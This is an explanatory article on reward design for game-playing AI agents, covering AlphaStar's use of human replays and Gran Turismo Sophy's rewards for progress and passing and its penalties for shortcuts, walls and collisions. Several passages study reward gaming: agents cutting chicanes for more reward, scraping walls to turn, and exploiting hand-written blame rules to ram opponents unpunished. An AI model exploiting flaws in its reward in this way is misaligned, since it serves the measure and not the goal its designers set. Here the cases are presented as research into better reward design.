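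Liu objects to the pseudo-rewards mainly because they lead the agent to imitate human players when it could be exploring new tactics. He objects to the penalty for the same reason, though he grants that it makes training more stable. Human players hoped that an AI would find strategies they had missed, but according to Liu, AlphaStar had too little freedom to do so. *AI and Wargaming* also warns that demonstrations can bias an agent toward human-like play.

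The final agent's games give this objection some support. Liu studied the 90 replays that DeepMind released, 30 for each race, and found that the agent's play was repetitive. As Protoss, it sent two light ground units called Adepts to harass the enemy's workers and then did the same with Oracles, whatever the opponent's race. As Zerg, it opened 93.3% of its games by adding a second base and then building Ravagers, a kind of mobile artillery. Liu contrasts this with the professional player Classic, who used six different tactics in six games against one opponent in a 2019 final.

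But the pseudo-rewards probably did not cause this repetition. They reward the agent for following many different human strategies, and they played no part in the ranked games, where the agent chose its own strategy. Liu attributes the repetition to the league. Each main agent learned the best response to a particular mixture of opponents, and one good opening may be the best response to the whole mixture. Repetition also did AlphaStar very little harm, because it played under anonymous accounts and its opponents did not know whom they were facing, whereas Classic's opponent could adapt from one game to the next. Vinyals and colleagues note that their ranked games did not measure how well the agent would hold up in repeated play against the same person.

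The exploiters are evidence that human data still allowed variety. They also started from the imitation policy, and many were repeatedly reset to it during training, yet they quickly tried many combinations of units, which the main agents did not. The main agents' range may have been narrower because they had to perform well against every opponent, while the exploiters only had to find a weakness.

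Liu also found games in which the agent failed to respond to something simple. In one, invisible Zerg units called Lurkers beat back its attacks for minutes, and it never built a unit that could detect them, although it had everything it needed to build one. In another, a human player won with a slightly altered cannon rush, although the agent had learned to stop the usual kind. In a third, the Terran agent spent five minutes trying to put up buildings where the rules do not allow them.

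These failures do not look like the result of too much imitation, because competent human players know that they need a detector against Lurkers, and an agent that copied them more faithfully should have built one. A z chosen in advance cannot help much here, because it describes what one player built against one opponent and includes nothing about when to change the plan.

Go offers a better reason to suspect that human data can hold an agent back. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from human games before it beat professional players. Liu points out that its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and surpassed it about a year later. Straka and colleagues also reached superhuman play in Generals.io, a much simpler strategy game, with a reward only for winning. But AlphaGo Zero could see the whole board and search through possible future moves. AlphaStar used no such search, and much of a StarCraft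 map is hidden from the player.

Liu considers a StarCraft agent that uses no human data ideal, but thinks one that uses replays only as a starting point is a more realistic target. DeepMind's experiment includes an agent of the second kind, which was rated 1,020, but it trained for only about two days. Testing whether human data limited AlphaStar would require training agents without the penalty or the pseudo-rewards for as long as the final version and with the same league, and DeepMind reports no such run.

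### What later StarCraft II agents kept

Mini-AlphaStar kept all three uses of human data: the imitation stage, the pseudo-rewards for following z and the penalty for straying. Liu and colleagues reduced the size of the network and the batches so that the agent could train on an ordinary commercial machine, and they describe its final performance as "not ideal". Because they changed the scale but not the method, their results provide little evidence about whether the pseudo-rewards are worth having. Ruo-Ze Liu led this project and also wrote *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, so the two papers' similar criticisms of human data are not independent.

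Two other agents followed in 2020, and both began by imitating human players. TStarBot-X, whose developers released its code, added hand-written rules to what the agent learned. Such rules build in knowledge of the game more directly than pseudo-rewards, because they constrain the agent's behavior without requiring it to learn from a reward. SCC was stronger, according to Liu, and beat professional players in June 2020. Its developers reported that it discovered strategies not seen in human play, so imitating humans first does not by itself prevent an agent from finding new strategies. However, Liu estimates that SCC performed about 295 effective actions a minute, compared with 182 for AlphaStar's Protoss agent, and that it did not have to move a camera. Some of its new strategies may have depended on those advantages.

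In 2023, researchers at Tencent published ROA-Star, which gave strategic goals a larger role by training its exploiters toward specific ones. AlphaStar's exploiters had looked for weaknesses without a strategy to follow. The researchers found that having goals made the exploiters much better at exposing weaknesses in the main agent and in the league as a whole.

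## How did Gran Turismo Sophy's rewards teach speed and overtaking?

Gran Turismo Sophy earned reward for the distance it covered along the track and for the ground it gained on nearby cars. It lost reward for leaving the track, touching walls, sliding and colliding with other cars. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar both received a reward for winning, but no term in Sophy's published reward function depends on who finishes first.

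Wurman and colleagues calculated the reward by multiplying eight terms by hand-tuned weights and adding them together. They used separate weights for the tracks Dragon Trail Seaside, Lago Maggiore and Circuit de la Sarthe. Three of the terms penalize collisions. The table gives the other five, before weighting, for one 0.1-second step.

| Term | Reward or penalty per step | Tracks |
|---|---|---|
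| Course progress | Metres gained along the centre line, or zero when off course | All three |
| Off-course penalty | −(seconds off course) × (speed in km/h)² | Seaside, Maggiore |
| | −(seconds off course) × (speed in km/h), doubled in the first and last chicanes | Sarthe |
| Wall penalty | −(seconds touching a wall) × (speed in km/h)² | All three |
| Tyre-slip penalty | −(slip ratio, capped at 1) × (slip angle), summed over the four tyres | Seaside, Maggiore |
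| Passing bonus | Metres gained on each nearby car, negative for metres lost | All three, but switched off in Sarthe's first and last chicanes |

A chicane is a tight sequence of bends that forces cars to slow down.

### Rewarding distance instead of lap time

The progress term comes from an earlier Gran Turismo project, two of whose researchers later worked on Sophy. In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020) wanted an agent that would minimize its lap time, but lap time is a sparse reward because it arrives only once a lap. So they found the point on the track's centre line closest to the car and rewarded the agent for how far that point had moved since the last step. In a tenth of a second, a car earns about 5.6 at 200 km/h and 8.3 at 300 km/h.

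The rewards for a full lap add up to the length of the track, however slowly the car goes. Speed pays because of discounting, which makes metres covered soon worth more than metres covered later. If l₀ is the car's distance along the track now, and l₁, l₂, l₃ and so on are its distances after each later step, the discounted sum of its progress is

(1 − γ)(l₁ + γl₂ + γ²l₃ + …) − l₀

The first part is a weighted average of the car's future positions, with most of the weight on the next few seconds. The agent can't change l₀, so it tries to get as far along the track as it can, as soon as it can. Potential-based shaping would instead give a reward of γl′ − l at each step. These rewards would cancel when added up, so fast and slow driving would get the same total. That cancellation is useful for a bonus added to another goal, but progress was the main goal here.

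Fuchs and colleagues' agent, trained with this reward and a penalty for hitting walls, beat the best human lap time in three combinations of car and track by 0.04 to 0.62 seconds. Two of the three had more than 52,000 human entrants.

Wurman and colleagues tested a more direct way to reward a fast lap, penalizing the agent by a fixed amount at every step. An agent that minimizes the total penalty finishes as quickly as possible. On Maggiore, this agent took more than 130 seconds or failed to finish, while the agent with the usual rewards averaged 114.47 seconds. The penalty is the same whether the car is speeding down a straight or stuck against a barrier, so the agent learns nothing useful until it completes a lap. Even then, Sophy's discount factor shrinks the value of a step saved at the end of the lap to less than a hundred-thousandth when measured from the start.

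### The price of a shortcut

A car rewarded for distance along the centre line could drive straight across the grass at a bend and still receive reward for the section it skipped. Wurman and colleagues prevented this by withholding the progress reward while the car was off course, which the game defines as having at least three tyres out of bounds.

Withholding the reward while a car is off the track isn't enough at a slow chicane, because a car that cuts across also keeps its speed. Suppose a chicane is 100 metres long and takes four seconds at 90 km/h. A car that stays on the track earns 100, one for each metre. Another car crosses 80 metres of grass at 288 km/h, which takes one second and earns nothing. In the other three seconds, it covers 240 metres of the straight beyond at the same speed and earns 240. The shortcut earns more than twice as much, so the agent also needs a penalty for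 taking it.

On Seaside and Maggiore, the penalty grew with the square of the car's speed. On Sarthe, where the cars could exceed 300 km/h, it grew only in proportion to speed. For a tenth of a second off course, before weighting, the two versions give:

| Speed | Progress reward withheld | Squared penalty | Linear penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 km/h | 5.6 | 4,000 | 20 |
| 300 km/h | 8.3 | 9,000 | 30 |

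A car going 50% faster receives 2.25 times the penalty under the squared version and 1.5 times the penalty under the linear one. Wurman and colleagues switched to the linear version to stop the values from exploding on Sarthe, where the cars were much faster and the corners especially easy to cut. A smaller weight on the squared penalty would have reduced the values at 300 km/h but also left only a small penalty for slow shortcuts.

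The linear and squared versions of the penalty also penalise the same shortcut differently. A faster car spends less time on the grass, so a fixed penalty per second would penalise it less for crossing. Multiplying by speed cancels this advantage, so the penalty per metre is the same at any speed. Multiplying by speed squared makes the penalty per metre increase with speed. An agent with the linear penalty therefore has a reason to stay off the grass, but no extra reason to slow down once it is there.

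Squared penalties also made training unstable. Sophy's value function, a second network, had to learn to predict these penalties. When ordinary steps have single-digit rewards and an occasional step has a penalty in the thousands, one bad prediction can produce an update large enough to spoil what the network has already learned. Wurman and colleagues therefore *clipped* the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update. If its overall size exceeded 10, they scaled it down to 10.

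Wurman and colleagues also trained agents for Maggiore without the off-course penalty. Averaged over five training runs for each version, the share of laps within the track limits fell from 98% to 90%, as one would expect. But the agents also became slower, taking 115.07 seconds a lap instead of 114.47. The researchers don't explain why. Maggiore may offer few shortcuts that save time, and the penalty may have steered the agents away from wasted practice on the grass.

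Sony AI's *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* (2022) describes a different result at Sarthe, where an agent trained without the penalty went faster by ignoring the track limits. In a real race, the game would have added 28 seconds of penalties for its shortcuts.

The penalty discouraged leaving the track but did not always prevent it. In the October 2021 race on Sarthe, both Sophy and the human drivers received small penalties for exceeding the track limits, mostly in the final chicane. *Residual-MPPI* (2024) describes Sophy's route as too aggressive, because the agent could keep the car stable on the simulated grass. The paper presents a way to adjust the trained policy so that the car stays on course. According to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026), this method needed as few as 100 laps of data, compared with 80,000 for one that used further reinforcement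 learning.

### Walls and sliding tyres

Fuchs and colleagues had found that an agent rewarded only for progress did not brake for sharp bends, but scraped along the wall and used it to turn. They blamed discounting, which makes the metres lost by braking now count for more than the time lost in a crash later.

The agent ignored a small fixed penalty for touching the wall, and a large one made it brake to a standstill to avoid any risk of contact. Fuchs and colleagues then made the penalty proportional to the square of the car's speed, and so to its kinetic energy. Hitting the wall at half the speed reduces this penalty to a quarter, so the agent can learn braking step by step, whereas a fixed penalty rewards it only once it avoids the wall completely. Sophy's wall penalty also used the squared speed, multiplied by the time spent in contact.

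The tyre-slip penalty had a different purpose. Sony AI's engineers considered progress and the penalties for walls and leaving the track sufficient in principle, and added the tyre term to speed up learning. It is therefore a shaped reward in the strict sense. For each tyre, the code multiplies two quantities:

- the *slip ratio*, which measures how far the tyre's rotation is out of step with the car's movement over the road
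- the *slip angle*, which is the angle between where the tyre points and where it is going

If all four tyres have a slip ratio of 0.1 and a slip angle of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), the penalty is 4 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.04. If the wheels lock in a slide, with a slip ratio of 1 and a slip angle of 0.5 radians, the penalty is 2, or 50 times as much. A tyre needs some slip angle to turn a car, so it helps that multiplying the two values keeps the penalty small in ordinary cornering. A car that locks its wheels but skids perfectly straight gets no penalty, because its slip angle is zero.

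Despite this penalty, Sophy still slid when sliding was fast. Sony AI describes the agent drifting through a series of bends with little loss of speed on Seaside, one of the two tracks where the penalty applied.

### Why Sophy followed instead of passing

These four terms were enough for time trials, in which Sophy drove alone, but not to teach it to race other cars. Wurman and colleagues found that when the car in front was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it, because it could earn plenty of progress reward without risking a crash.

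Suppose Sophy is 10 metres behind a rival and both are doing 60 metres a second (216 km/h). Sophy earns 60 points a second by staying there. If it overtakes and gets 20 metres ahead, it gains 30 metres and earns an extra 30 points. If it crashes and stops for five seconds, it loses 300. Ignoring discounting and the separate penalties for collisions, overtaking is worthwhile only if the chance of a crash is below about 9%. A driver who needs to win might accept a much higher risk than Sophy, for which second place was worth almost as much as first.

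The remedy came from another early Gran Turismo project. Song, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Overtaking in Gran Turismo Sport Using Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded an agent for every metre it gained on a nearby car, both while catching up and while pulling away. Sophy's passing bonus does the same. If d is the distance to a rival along the track, positive when the rival is in front, and d′ is the distance one step later, the bonus is

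d − d′

summed over all nearby rivals. Progress already pays for the metres Sophy gains by overtaking, and the bonus pays for them again. In the example above, with equal weights on progress and passing, a successful pass is worth 60 instead of 30. A crash costs 330, because the rival also pulls away from 10 metres ahead to 40, beyond which the bonus no longer counts. The attempt is now worthwhile if the chance of a crash is below about 15%, and a larger weight on passing would raise that limit.

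The agent also gets feedback long before it completes a pass. This matters early in training, when it may try many times before it overtakes another car. Song and colleagues addressed this problem by training their agent in three stages: first alone, then with another car, and finally with higher penalties for collisions. Wurman and colleagues instead mixed solo driving and racing throughout Sophy's training.

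### Why losing a place costs as much as gaining one

Sophy received a bonus when it gained ground on a rival and a penalty of the same size when the rival gained ground. With a fixed bonus for each overtake, an agent might let a rival back past and overtake it again, like the bicycle that earned reward by riding in circles. Wurman and colleagues chose the symmetric reward to remove such loops and to encourage the agent to defend its position.

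Even with discounting, an agent earns less by repeatedly gaining and losing the same ground than by keeping it. An agent that gains 10 metres at once and keeps them earns 10, while one that gains 10 metres, loses them five seconds later, regains them after another five and continues in this way earns only about 6.3 in discounted reward.

The bonus applied only to cars up to 40 metres in front or 20 metres behind, so a complete pass across this window earned a bonus of 60. At 300 km/h, a car covers 40 metres in about half a second. Without a distance limit, Sophy would have received a large reward whenever a distant rival spun off, even if Sophy had not caused the spin.

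The window also favours attack over defence. Sophy earned reward for closing in on a car 35 metres ahead, but was not penalised for a car approaching from behind until the gap fell to 20 metres. Song and colleagues had used the same range in both directions and checked only whether the rival was in range at the end of the step, so the agent was not penalised for the last few metres when a rival dropped out of range. Sophy's version counts the step if the rival was in range at either the start or the end.

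The passing bonus's 40-metre limit may have made Sophy worse at catching cars further ahead. In their replies in Nature's *Peer Review File*, Sophy's developers say that the July 2021 agent failed to use its speed when a car was 50 to 70 metres ahead, and so could not catch up. The published passing bonus gives no reward at that distance. However, the developers corrected the fault by changing the practice scenarios and do not mention the limit as a cause.

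Wurman and colleagues turned the passing bonus off in Sarthe's first and last chicanes. Going off course stopped the progress reward but not the passing bonus, so an agent could otherwise have received up to 60 for cutting a chicane to get past a rival. The change also meant that passing gains and losses no longer always cancelled out. A car that lost 20 metres to a rival inside a chicane received no passing penalty, but it could receive a bonus of 20 for regaining them afterwards. Wurman and colleagues report no agent that exploited this, and the progress reward gave Sophy a reason not to slow down.

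Even these measures did not fully work. Sophy's developers told the referees that the agent still tried to pass in Sarthe's final chicane and got penalties for it, when it could easily have passed later in the race.

To measure what the passing bonus contributed, Wurman and colleagues trained a version of Sophy without it, then raced teams of four of each version against a slightly weaker version of the agent. The usual agent averaged 19.73 points per race, and the one without the bonus averaged 14.88. Under the exhibition races' points system, a car loses about as much by finishing fourth instead of first. The second-lowest average in the comparison, 16.73, came from a version trained without the practice scenarios for slipstreaming, in which a car gains speed in the low-pressure air behind another, and with all of its experience stored in one pool.

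### A ten-second horizon and no reward for winning

Sophy's discount factor was 0.9896, and it made ten decisions a second. Its horizon was therefore

0.1 / (1 − 0.9896) = 9.6 seconds

A reward ten seconds away keeps 35% of its value, one 30 seconds away keeps 4%, and one a minute away keeps 0.2%. The shortest exhibition race lasted about seven minutes. If Wurman and colleagues had added a reward for winning it, that reward would have been worth less than a billionth of a billionth of its full value at the start of the race.

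A reward for winning would also have had few finished races to apply to. Sophy's main practice scenarios placed it somewhere on the track near up to seven opponents and ended after 150 seconds, which is less than one lap of Sarthe. In the published pseudocode, driving is a task without an end. Winning mattered when people searched the thousands of policies from training for those most likely to beat the human drivers without incurring penalties.

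A short horizon does less harm in racing than it would in Dota 2. A driver who is faster over the next ten seconds usually finishes in a better position, whereas a Dota 2 team may have to give up gold now for an advantage ten minutes later. OpenAI Five's final horizon of 14 minutes was almost 90 times as long as Sophy's.

Sophy's weaknesses were in the parts of racing that require planning further ahead. Wurman and colleagues report that it took the first chance to pass on a straight, and sometimes left its rival enough room to use the slipstream and pass it back. The passing bonus encourages early passes even when they don't last. Suppose Sophy can pass now and lose the place again 15 seconds later, or wait 15 seconds and pass for good. If each pass is worth 60 and happens all at once, a change of place 15 seconds later is discounted to 12.5. Passing now is therefore worth 60 − 12.5 = 47.5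 and waiting only 12.5, so the bonus favors passing now even though Sophy ends up behind.

Sophy also fought to pass rivals who were about to serve a penalty. The game makes a penalized car slow to 100 km/h in certain zones, so a driver could wait and pass safely.

J. Christian Gerdes, a referee for the paper who has worked on full-size automated race cars, saw a similar problem in the July race on Seaside. Three Sophys fought one another and fell behind the cars ahead. He wrote that an experienced driver would have followed the car in front and caught up with the pack, since passing and defending slow both cars. He attributed the behavior to a passing reward with too short a horizon. The reward also had no equivalent of OpenAI Five's team spirit, so Sophy gained as much from passing a teammate as from passing a human.

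The developers agreed that Sophy lacked strategy but pointed to other faults in the July agent, including timidity around other cars and poor starts. The October agent won easily after they improved its practice scenarios and opponents, enlarged its network and made small changes to its rewards. So Sophy beat top drivers despite its short horizon, though its speed may have made up for poor decisions. Nobody has published a comparison of Sophy agents with different horizons.

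### What later agents kept

Later Gran Turismo agents kept most of these terms. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) trained a time-trial agent that saw the track through a camera. It made the penalties for wall contact and leaving the track proportional to speed rather than speed squared, and added a penalty for inconsistent steering. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) extended this approach to races, with rewards for progress and overtaking and penalties for shortcuts, barrier contact and abrupt steering. Neither paper lists a tyre-slip penalty.

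Other reward functions can produce equally good drivers. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to write rewards for an agent that would win races and show good sportsmanship. A second model compared the trained agents, and a person commented on the best one after each round. In races against 19 of the game's built-in drivers on Maggiore, three of the ten resulting agents finished higher on average than a later version of Sophy. Across all the reward functions they used in training, Ma and colleagues found almost no relationship between how closely a function resembled Sophy's and how well its agent raced.

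## How did Gran Turismo Sophy's penalties encode fair racing?

Gran Turismo Sophy lost reward for every collision with another car, whoever caused it, and lost more for the kinds of contact that human referees usually punish. Sony AI's team first tried to penalize only the collisions that were Sophy's fault, but every rule they wrote for assigning fault left some collisions unpunished, and the trained agents pushed other cars out of the way. The simpler penalties, together with carefully chosen practice opponents and human testers, produced an agent fit to race against champions.

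Race referees, called stewards, review each incident during the race and decide which driver, if any, gets a penalty. They accept some accidental contact and consider context, such as how the contact affects what the cars do next. The written rules leave much to their judgement. In Digital Trends' *Gran Turismo Sophy devs explain how it taught an AI racer*, Peter Wurman, who led the project, gives the example of a rule against blocking a "legitimate passing opportunity" and says that such "fuzzy words" were hard to program. The game's signals to Sophy show when two cars touch, but not who caused the contact or whether a steward would punish it.

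Fault can also depend on another driver's mistake. If a human brakes slightly early for a corner, Sophy may run into the back of the car, and the stewards will penalize Sophy. But a driver who keeps far enough back to rule out every such accident will never overtake. Wurman and colleagues point out that in chess and Go, one player's poor move never results in a penalty for the other.

Without collision penalties, shoving a rival aside could be the best way to earn progress and passing rewards. The designers therefore wanted penalties that would change the optimal policy, which potential-based shaping cannot do.

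### Too timid to race

The team first penalized Sophy for any collision. Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes early tests against skilled drivers at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes Gran Turismo. Sophy sometimes braked unnecessarily near other cars or gave way when one approached. Human opponents could have exploited this by driving at Sophy until it moved aside.

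Sophy lost reward for collisions that other drivers caused, so it had a reason to avoid any car that might hit it, even when the stewards would have punished the other driver.

The size of the collision penalty affects how much risk Sophy should take. Suppose that holding its line beside a rival earns Sophy 5 more reward than backing off, but carries a 10% chance of a collision. A penalty of 20 lowers the expected reward for holding its line by 2, so Sophy still does better to hold it, whereas a penalty of 100 lowers it by 10, so Sophy does better to back off.

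To show the effect more clearly, the team trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove on alone. Sophy's short horizon helps explain why this could be worthwhile. At 60 metres a second, Sophy earns 6 in progress reward per step, before weighting. With its discount factor of 0.9896, driving at that speed forever is worth 6 / (1 − 0.9896), or about 577. If the collision penalty were 6,000, a 10% chance of a collision would reduce the expected reward by 600, so Sophy would do better to stop.

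### Rules for assigning blame

The team then looked for a way to penalize Sophy only for collisions it caused. They considered training a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to predict which car was to blame. But they had too few collisions that had already been judged, so they wrote rules by hand, using the limited data and conversations with stewards.

Gran Turismo Sophy's developers tried several sets of rules. According to Sony AI, each produced an agent that found ways to hit opponents without losing reward. The problem grew worse as the rules became more detailed. Wurman and colleagues report that when they tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive.

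Sony AI does not describe the individual loopholes, but one could arise if a rule always blamed the car behind. An agent half a length ahead of a rival could then push against it through a corner, or cut in front of it and brake, without being penalized. The designers could add an exception for sudden braking, but the agent would still not be penalized for pushing against the rival.

A rule can also be right about 95% of the collisions in a set of human races and still fail in training, because an agent that gains ground from the other 5% will learn to cause more of them. A classifier would probably have had the same weakness, even with plenty of training data, because the agent's collisions would have become less like the ones in that data.

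Just over a week before the July 2021 event, the team tested its latest agents against some of Polyphony Digital's best drivers. The agents crashed into cars to push them aside and blocked aggressively when others tried to pass. The team was told that officials would throw the agents out of the real event for poor sportsmanship. In the week that remained, the team changed the rewards and other training settings, then trained and tested a new batch of agents.

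### The three penalties

The main change that week was to penalize every collision again, this time lightly, and to add larger penalties for especially bad contact. Wurman and colleagues give three terms, each with its own weight, and the code adds them to the rewards for progress and passing.

The *any-collision penalty* is −1 at each step in which Sophy touches at least one other car, and 0 otherwise.

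The *rear-end penalty* applies when Sophy touches a car that is ahead of it along the track. If v is Sophy's velocity and vᵢ is the velocity of the other car, the penalty is

−|v − vᵢ|²

summed over all such cars.

The *unsporting-collision penalty*, which the team used only on the Sarthe track, is −1 when Sophy rear-ends or sideswipes a car on a straight. It is also −1 for any collision in a curve, unless another car rear-ended Sophy.

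The table shows what several collisions would cost for one step of contact, before weighting, if the code measures speed in metres per second.

| Collision | Any collision | Rear-end | Unsporting (Sarthe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival runs into the back of Sophy | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sophy hits the car in front on a straight, going 2 m/s faster | −1 | −4 | −1 |
| Sophy hits the car in front on a straight, going 10 m/s faster | −1 | −100 | −1 |
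| A rival slightly behind turns into Sophy's side in a curve | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The any-collision penalty closes the loopholes because it applies to every contact. It also punishes a long shove more than a tap. If the contact signal stays on for a full second, Sophy loses ten times as much reward as it does for a single step. The penalty is unfair to Sophy in the first row of the table, where the rival is clearly at fault, but the team could keep it small because the other two terms covered the worst cases.

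Running into the car in front was one of the most common ways to make an opponent lose control and to earn a penalty from the stewards. The reward function squares the difference in speed, so it penalizes a hard hit far more than a gentle bump. Sophy can therefore gradually learn to brake, as it does with the wall penalty.

The rear-end penalty formula checks only whether the other car is further along the track. It therefore also applies when two cars touch side by side and the rival is slightly ahead. The cars' speeds are usually similar in that case, so the penalty is small. A difference of 1 metre per second gives a penalty of −1.

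On Sarthe, these two terms were not enough because the speeds were so high. Wurman and colleagues found that raising the any-collision penalty there made Sophy very timid, so they added the unsporting-collision penalty instead. This is another hand-written rule about blame, but a cautious one, because Sophy loses reward in a curve even if a rival turns into it. Any contact that escaped this rule would still incur the any-collision penalty.

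All three terms apply only when cars touch. Polyphony Digital's drivers had complained about aggressive blocking as well as ramming, but Sophy lost no reward for forcing a rival to brake or run wide without contact. The passing bonus also rewarded it for keeping rivals behind. Sophy could learn to leave room only because blocking sometimes leads to a collision. In his interview with Digital Trends, Wurman mentions a reward for letting cars behind get past, but the published reward function has no such term.

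### Removing the penalties

To measure what the penalties contributed, Wurman and colleagues trained one version of Sophy without the any-collision penalty and another with no collision penalties. Teams of four raced on Sarthe against four copies of the October agent, in sets of ten seven-lap races. The researchers recorded each team's score and its "questionable collisions", a rough count of contacts that might earn a penalty.

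Sophy became notably more aggressive as the researchers removed penalties, and the test drivers and stewards judged both versions with fewer penalties much too unsporting. The chart of these results has a scale that goes up to 120 questionable collisions, while the chart for agents with different practice opponents goes up to only 50. This suggests that the penalties affected contact more than the choice of practice opponents did.

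The agent without the any-collision penalty is the more informative of the two, because it still lost reward for rear-ending cars and for unsporting contact. If those penalties had covered everything the stewards cared about, removing the general one should have made little difference. Instead, the stewards and drivers found the agent unacceptable, as the team would have expected from its experience with blame rules. Human judgment matters here because an automated count of questionable collisions could miss the same faults as the reward.

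### Why the old penalty stopped causing timidity

A penalty for every collision made the early agents too cautious. The final agent was also penalised for every collision but still raced hard, according to Sony AI, because Sophy had become better at driving near other cars and had practised against better opponents.

In the earlier example, holding a line beside a rival was worth 5 and carried a 10% chance of a collision, so a collision penalty of 100 made it a bad choice. If better driving cuts the chance to 1%, the expected penalty falls from 10 to 1, and Sophy should hold its line. A penalty that deters a clumsy driver may therefore hardly affect a skilled one.

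Sophy's driving improved partly because the team used larger networks, a better learning algorithm and a wider mix of practice situations. They also changed how the network received information about other cars. At first they used up to about two dozen virtual rays that spread out from Sophy's car and measured the distance to any car they hit. A car between two rays could go undetected, and a distance alone does not show whether the car ahead is slowing down.

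The team then divided the area around Sophy into a grid and listed the speed, steering angle and position of the nearest car in each cell. This hid any other car in the same cell. The network's predictions could also jump when a car crossed from one cell to the next, even if the car had hardly moved.

The final version listed up to seven cars ahead and up to seven behind, with each list in order of distance. The lists covered 60 metres ahead, or 75 on Sarthe, and 20 metres behind. Each entry gave a car's position, velocity and acceleration, so Sophy could respond when a rival began to brake.

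Sony AI illustrates the result with a moment from the October races when Sophy was beside another car on a straight. Sophy's value function gave a high value to driving straight on, even with the other car very close, but the value dropped sharply for steering into it. An agent that had only learned to avoid other cars would have given a low value to being that close.

Sophy's data represented each rival as a single point and did not include which way the car was facing. Sophy could detect cars behind it as precisely as cars in front, and it practised only against opponents with the same all-round awareness. Wurman and colleagues note that it therefore never learned to exploit human drivers' blind spots on purpose. For the same reason, it had no practice at staying out of them.

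### Learning manners from the other cars

In Dota 2 and StarCraft II, the agents trained largely against copies of themselves. Wurman and colleagues found this inadequate for racing because copies of Sophy drove too precisely to prepare it for a human who braked early. They instead trained Sophy against a mix of hand-picked earlier agents and the slower drivers built into the game.

In one experiment, Sony AI changed only these practice opponents. The team trained five agents from scratch against each of three groups of opponents, then raced them in teams of four against the October version of Sophy on Sarthe. A score of 19.5 would be a tie.

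The baseline agents practised against the October agent's mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved earlier agents. They had the highest scores and the fewest collisions that they might have caused.

The agents that practised only against built-in drivers had middling scores and caused many collisions. Sony AI says the built-in drivers behaved too much alike, so the agents never learned to deal with anyone else. Wurman and colleagues say that these agents learned to be too aggressive. Both explanations could be true, but misjudging what a rival will do would call for more varied practice, while accepting too much risk might call for a larger penalty.

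Other agents trained against earlier versions of Sophy that tended to cause accidents. They learned to stay away from other cars instead of becoming aggressive themselves, and they scored poorly. Sony AI compares this to "learned helplessness". When any nearby car is likely to crash into the agent, skill does little to reduce the risk, and the collision penalty makes keeping clear the best choice.

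The same penalties thus led to reckless, timid or competitive driving, depending on which opponents Sophy trained against. The comparison favors the baseline agents, since they faced an opponent much like the ones they had practised against. A test against human drivers would have been fairer, though much harder to repeat often enough.

A later result fits Sony AI's explanation. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* tests a version of Sophy against built-in drivers, the only opponents it had trained against. On Sarthe, this version spent less time in contact with other cars than the paper's camera-based agent, which had trained against the same drivers. Training against built-in drivers can apparently be enough for an agent to race fairly cleanly against them, even if it prepares the agent poorly for other opponents.

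### The two races against champions

In July 2021, Sophy received penalties for contact but also drove too timidly. It led 40 points to 38 after two races, but lost the double-points race at Sarthe 48 to 30. On the last lap, a Sophy car overtook Tomoaki Yamanaka for second place. When he attacked again on the next straight, the Sophy car braked and let him through.

Sony AI traced this mainly to the practice opponents, which could not catch up once Sophy had passed them, so Sophy had little experience of a rival trying to retake a position. The team trained faster, well-behaved opponents and added a test that recreated Yamanaka's pass, so it could reject agents that braked. In October, a Sophy car passed Yamanaka at almost the same place, refused to yield when the two were nearly side by side, and won the race. Sophy's team won the October event 104 points to 52.

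Michael Spranger, then Sony AI's chief operating officer, told Digital Trends that the team lost in July because Sophy was too timid. Yamanaka's pass alone did not decide the result, since the humans would still have won by 82 to 74 if Sophy had kept second place. But Sophy had also been slow to close on cars well ahead of it, which took up most of its race on Sarthe.

The published reports also include the stewards' decisions on contact for the whole July event and for the October race on Sarthe, which had the most incidents of any race that day.

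| Event | Points, Sophy to humans | Decisions against Sophy | Decisions against humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021, all races | 70–86 | 2 penalties, 1 warning | 1 penalty |
| October 2021, Sarthe only | 50–28 | 2 penalties | 1 penalty, 2 warnings |

Sophy's team received four of these six penalties, but six is too small a sample to show that Sophy drove less fairly than the humans. If each penalty were equally likely to go to either team, Sophy's would get four or more about a third of the time. Including warnings, five decisions went against Sophy and four against the humans.

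The start on Sarthe was the hardest part to get right. All eight cars accelerated from a standstill and reached the first chicane in a tight group. Eight copies of Sophy could get through fairly smoothly, but with humans in the race there was always some bumping. Wurman and colleagues tried many variations of the reward function to find an agent whose starts the test drivers would accept without it losing too many places. In October, Sophy used the resulting policy for the first 2,100 metres and then switched to a slightly more competitive one.

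Even so, the Sophy car that started in front collided with a human in the first chicane, slid off the track and fell to last place. It recovered to win the race. The same drivers then ran a friendly rematch in which Sophy used the gentler policy throughout, and the results were similar. One race is weak evidence, but it suggests that Sophy could have driven a little less aggressively and still achieved similar results.

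Sophy was an acceptable opponent by the stewards' standard. It raced the best human drivers, drew about as many complaints as they did, and won. But its reward function covered only part of what stewards look for: contact and a few obvious signs of fault. It left out blocking without contact and what happened to the other car after a collision. Test drivers caught much of what it missed by rejecting agents that still drove badly. The two events also involved only eight cars, three tracks and professional drivers who race cleanly.

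### Racing against the public

Sony AI kept working on Sophy's etiquette after the *Nature* paper. When Sophy raced four top drivers in Monaco in November 2022, Sony AI (2022) listed avoiding penalties among the human racing habits it was training. One of the drivers, Takuma Miyazono, said that as Sophy's "driving etiquette improves, it's almost like driving against another human being".

Players of Gran Turismo 7 could race Sophy for a limited time from February 2023. Spranger described this version to Digital Trends as "competitive but polite". He said it would try to overtake but would not "divebomb" players, which means braking very late into a corner to lunge past them. The team had also encouraged it to stay within the track's lines. The earlier agent sometimes put two tyres on the grass, which the game allows but Polyphony Digital did not consider a good example.

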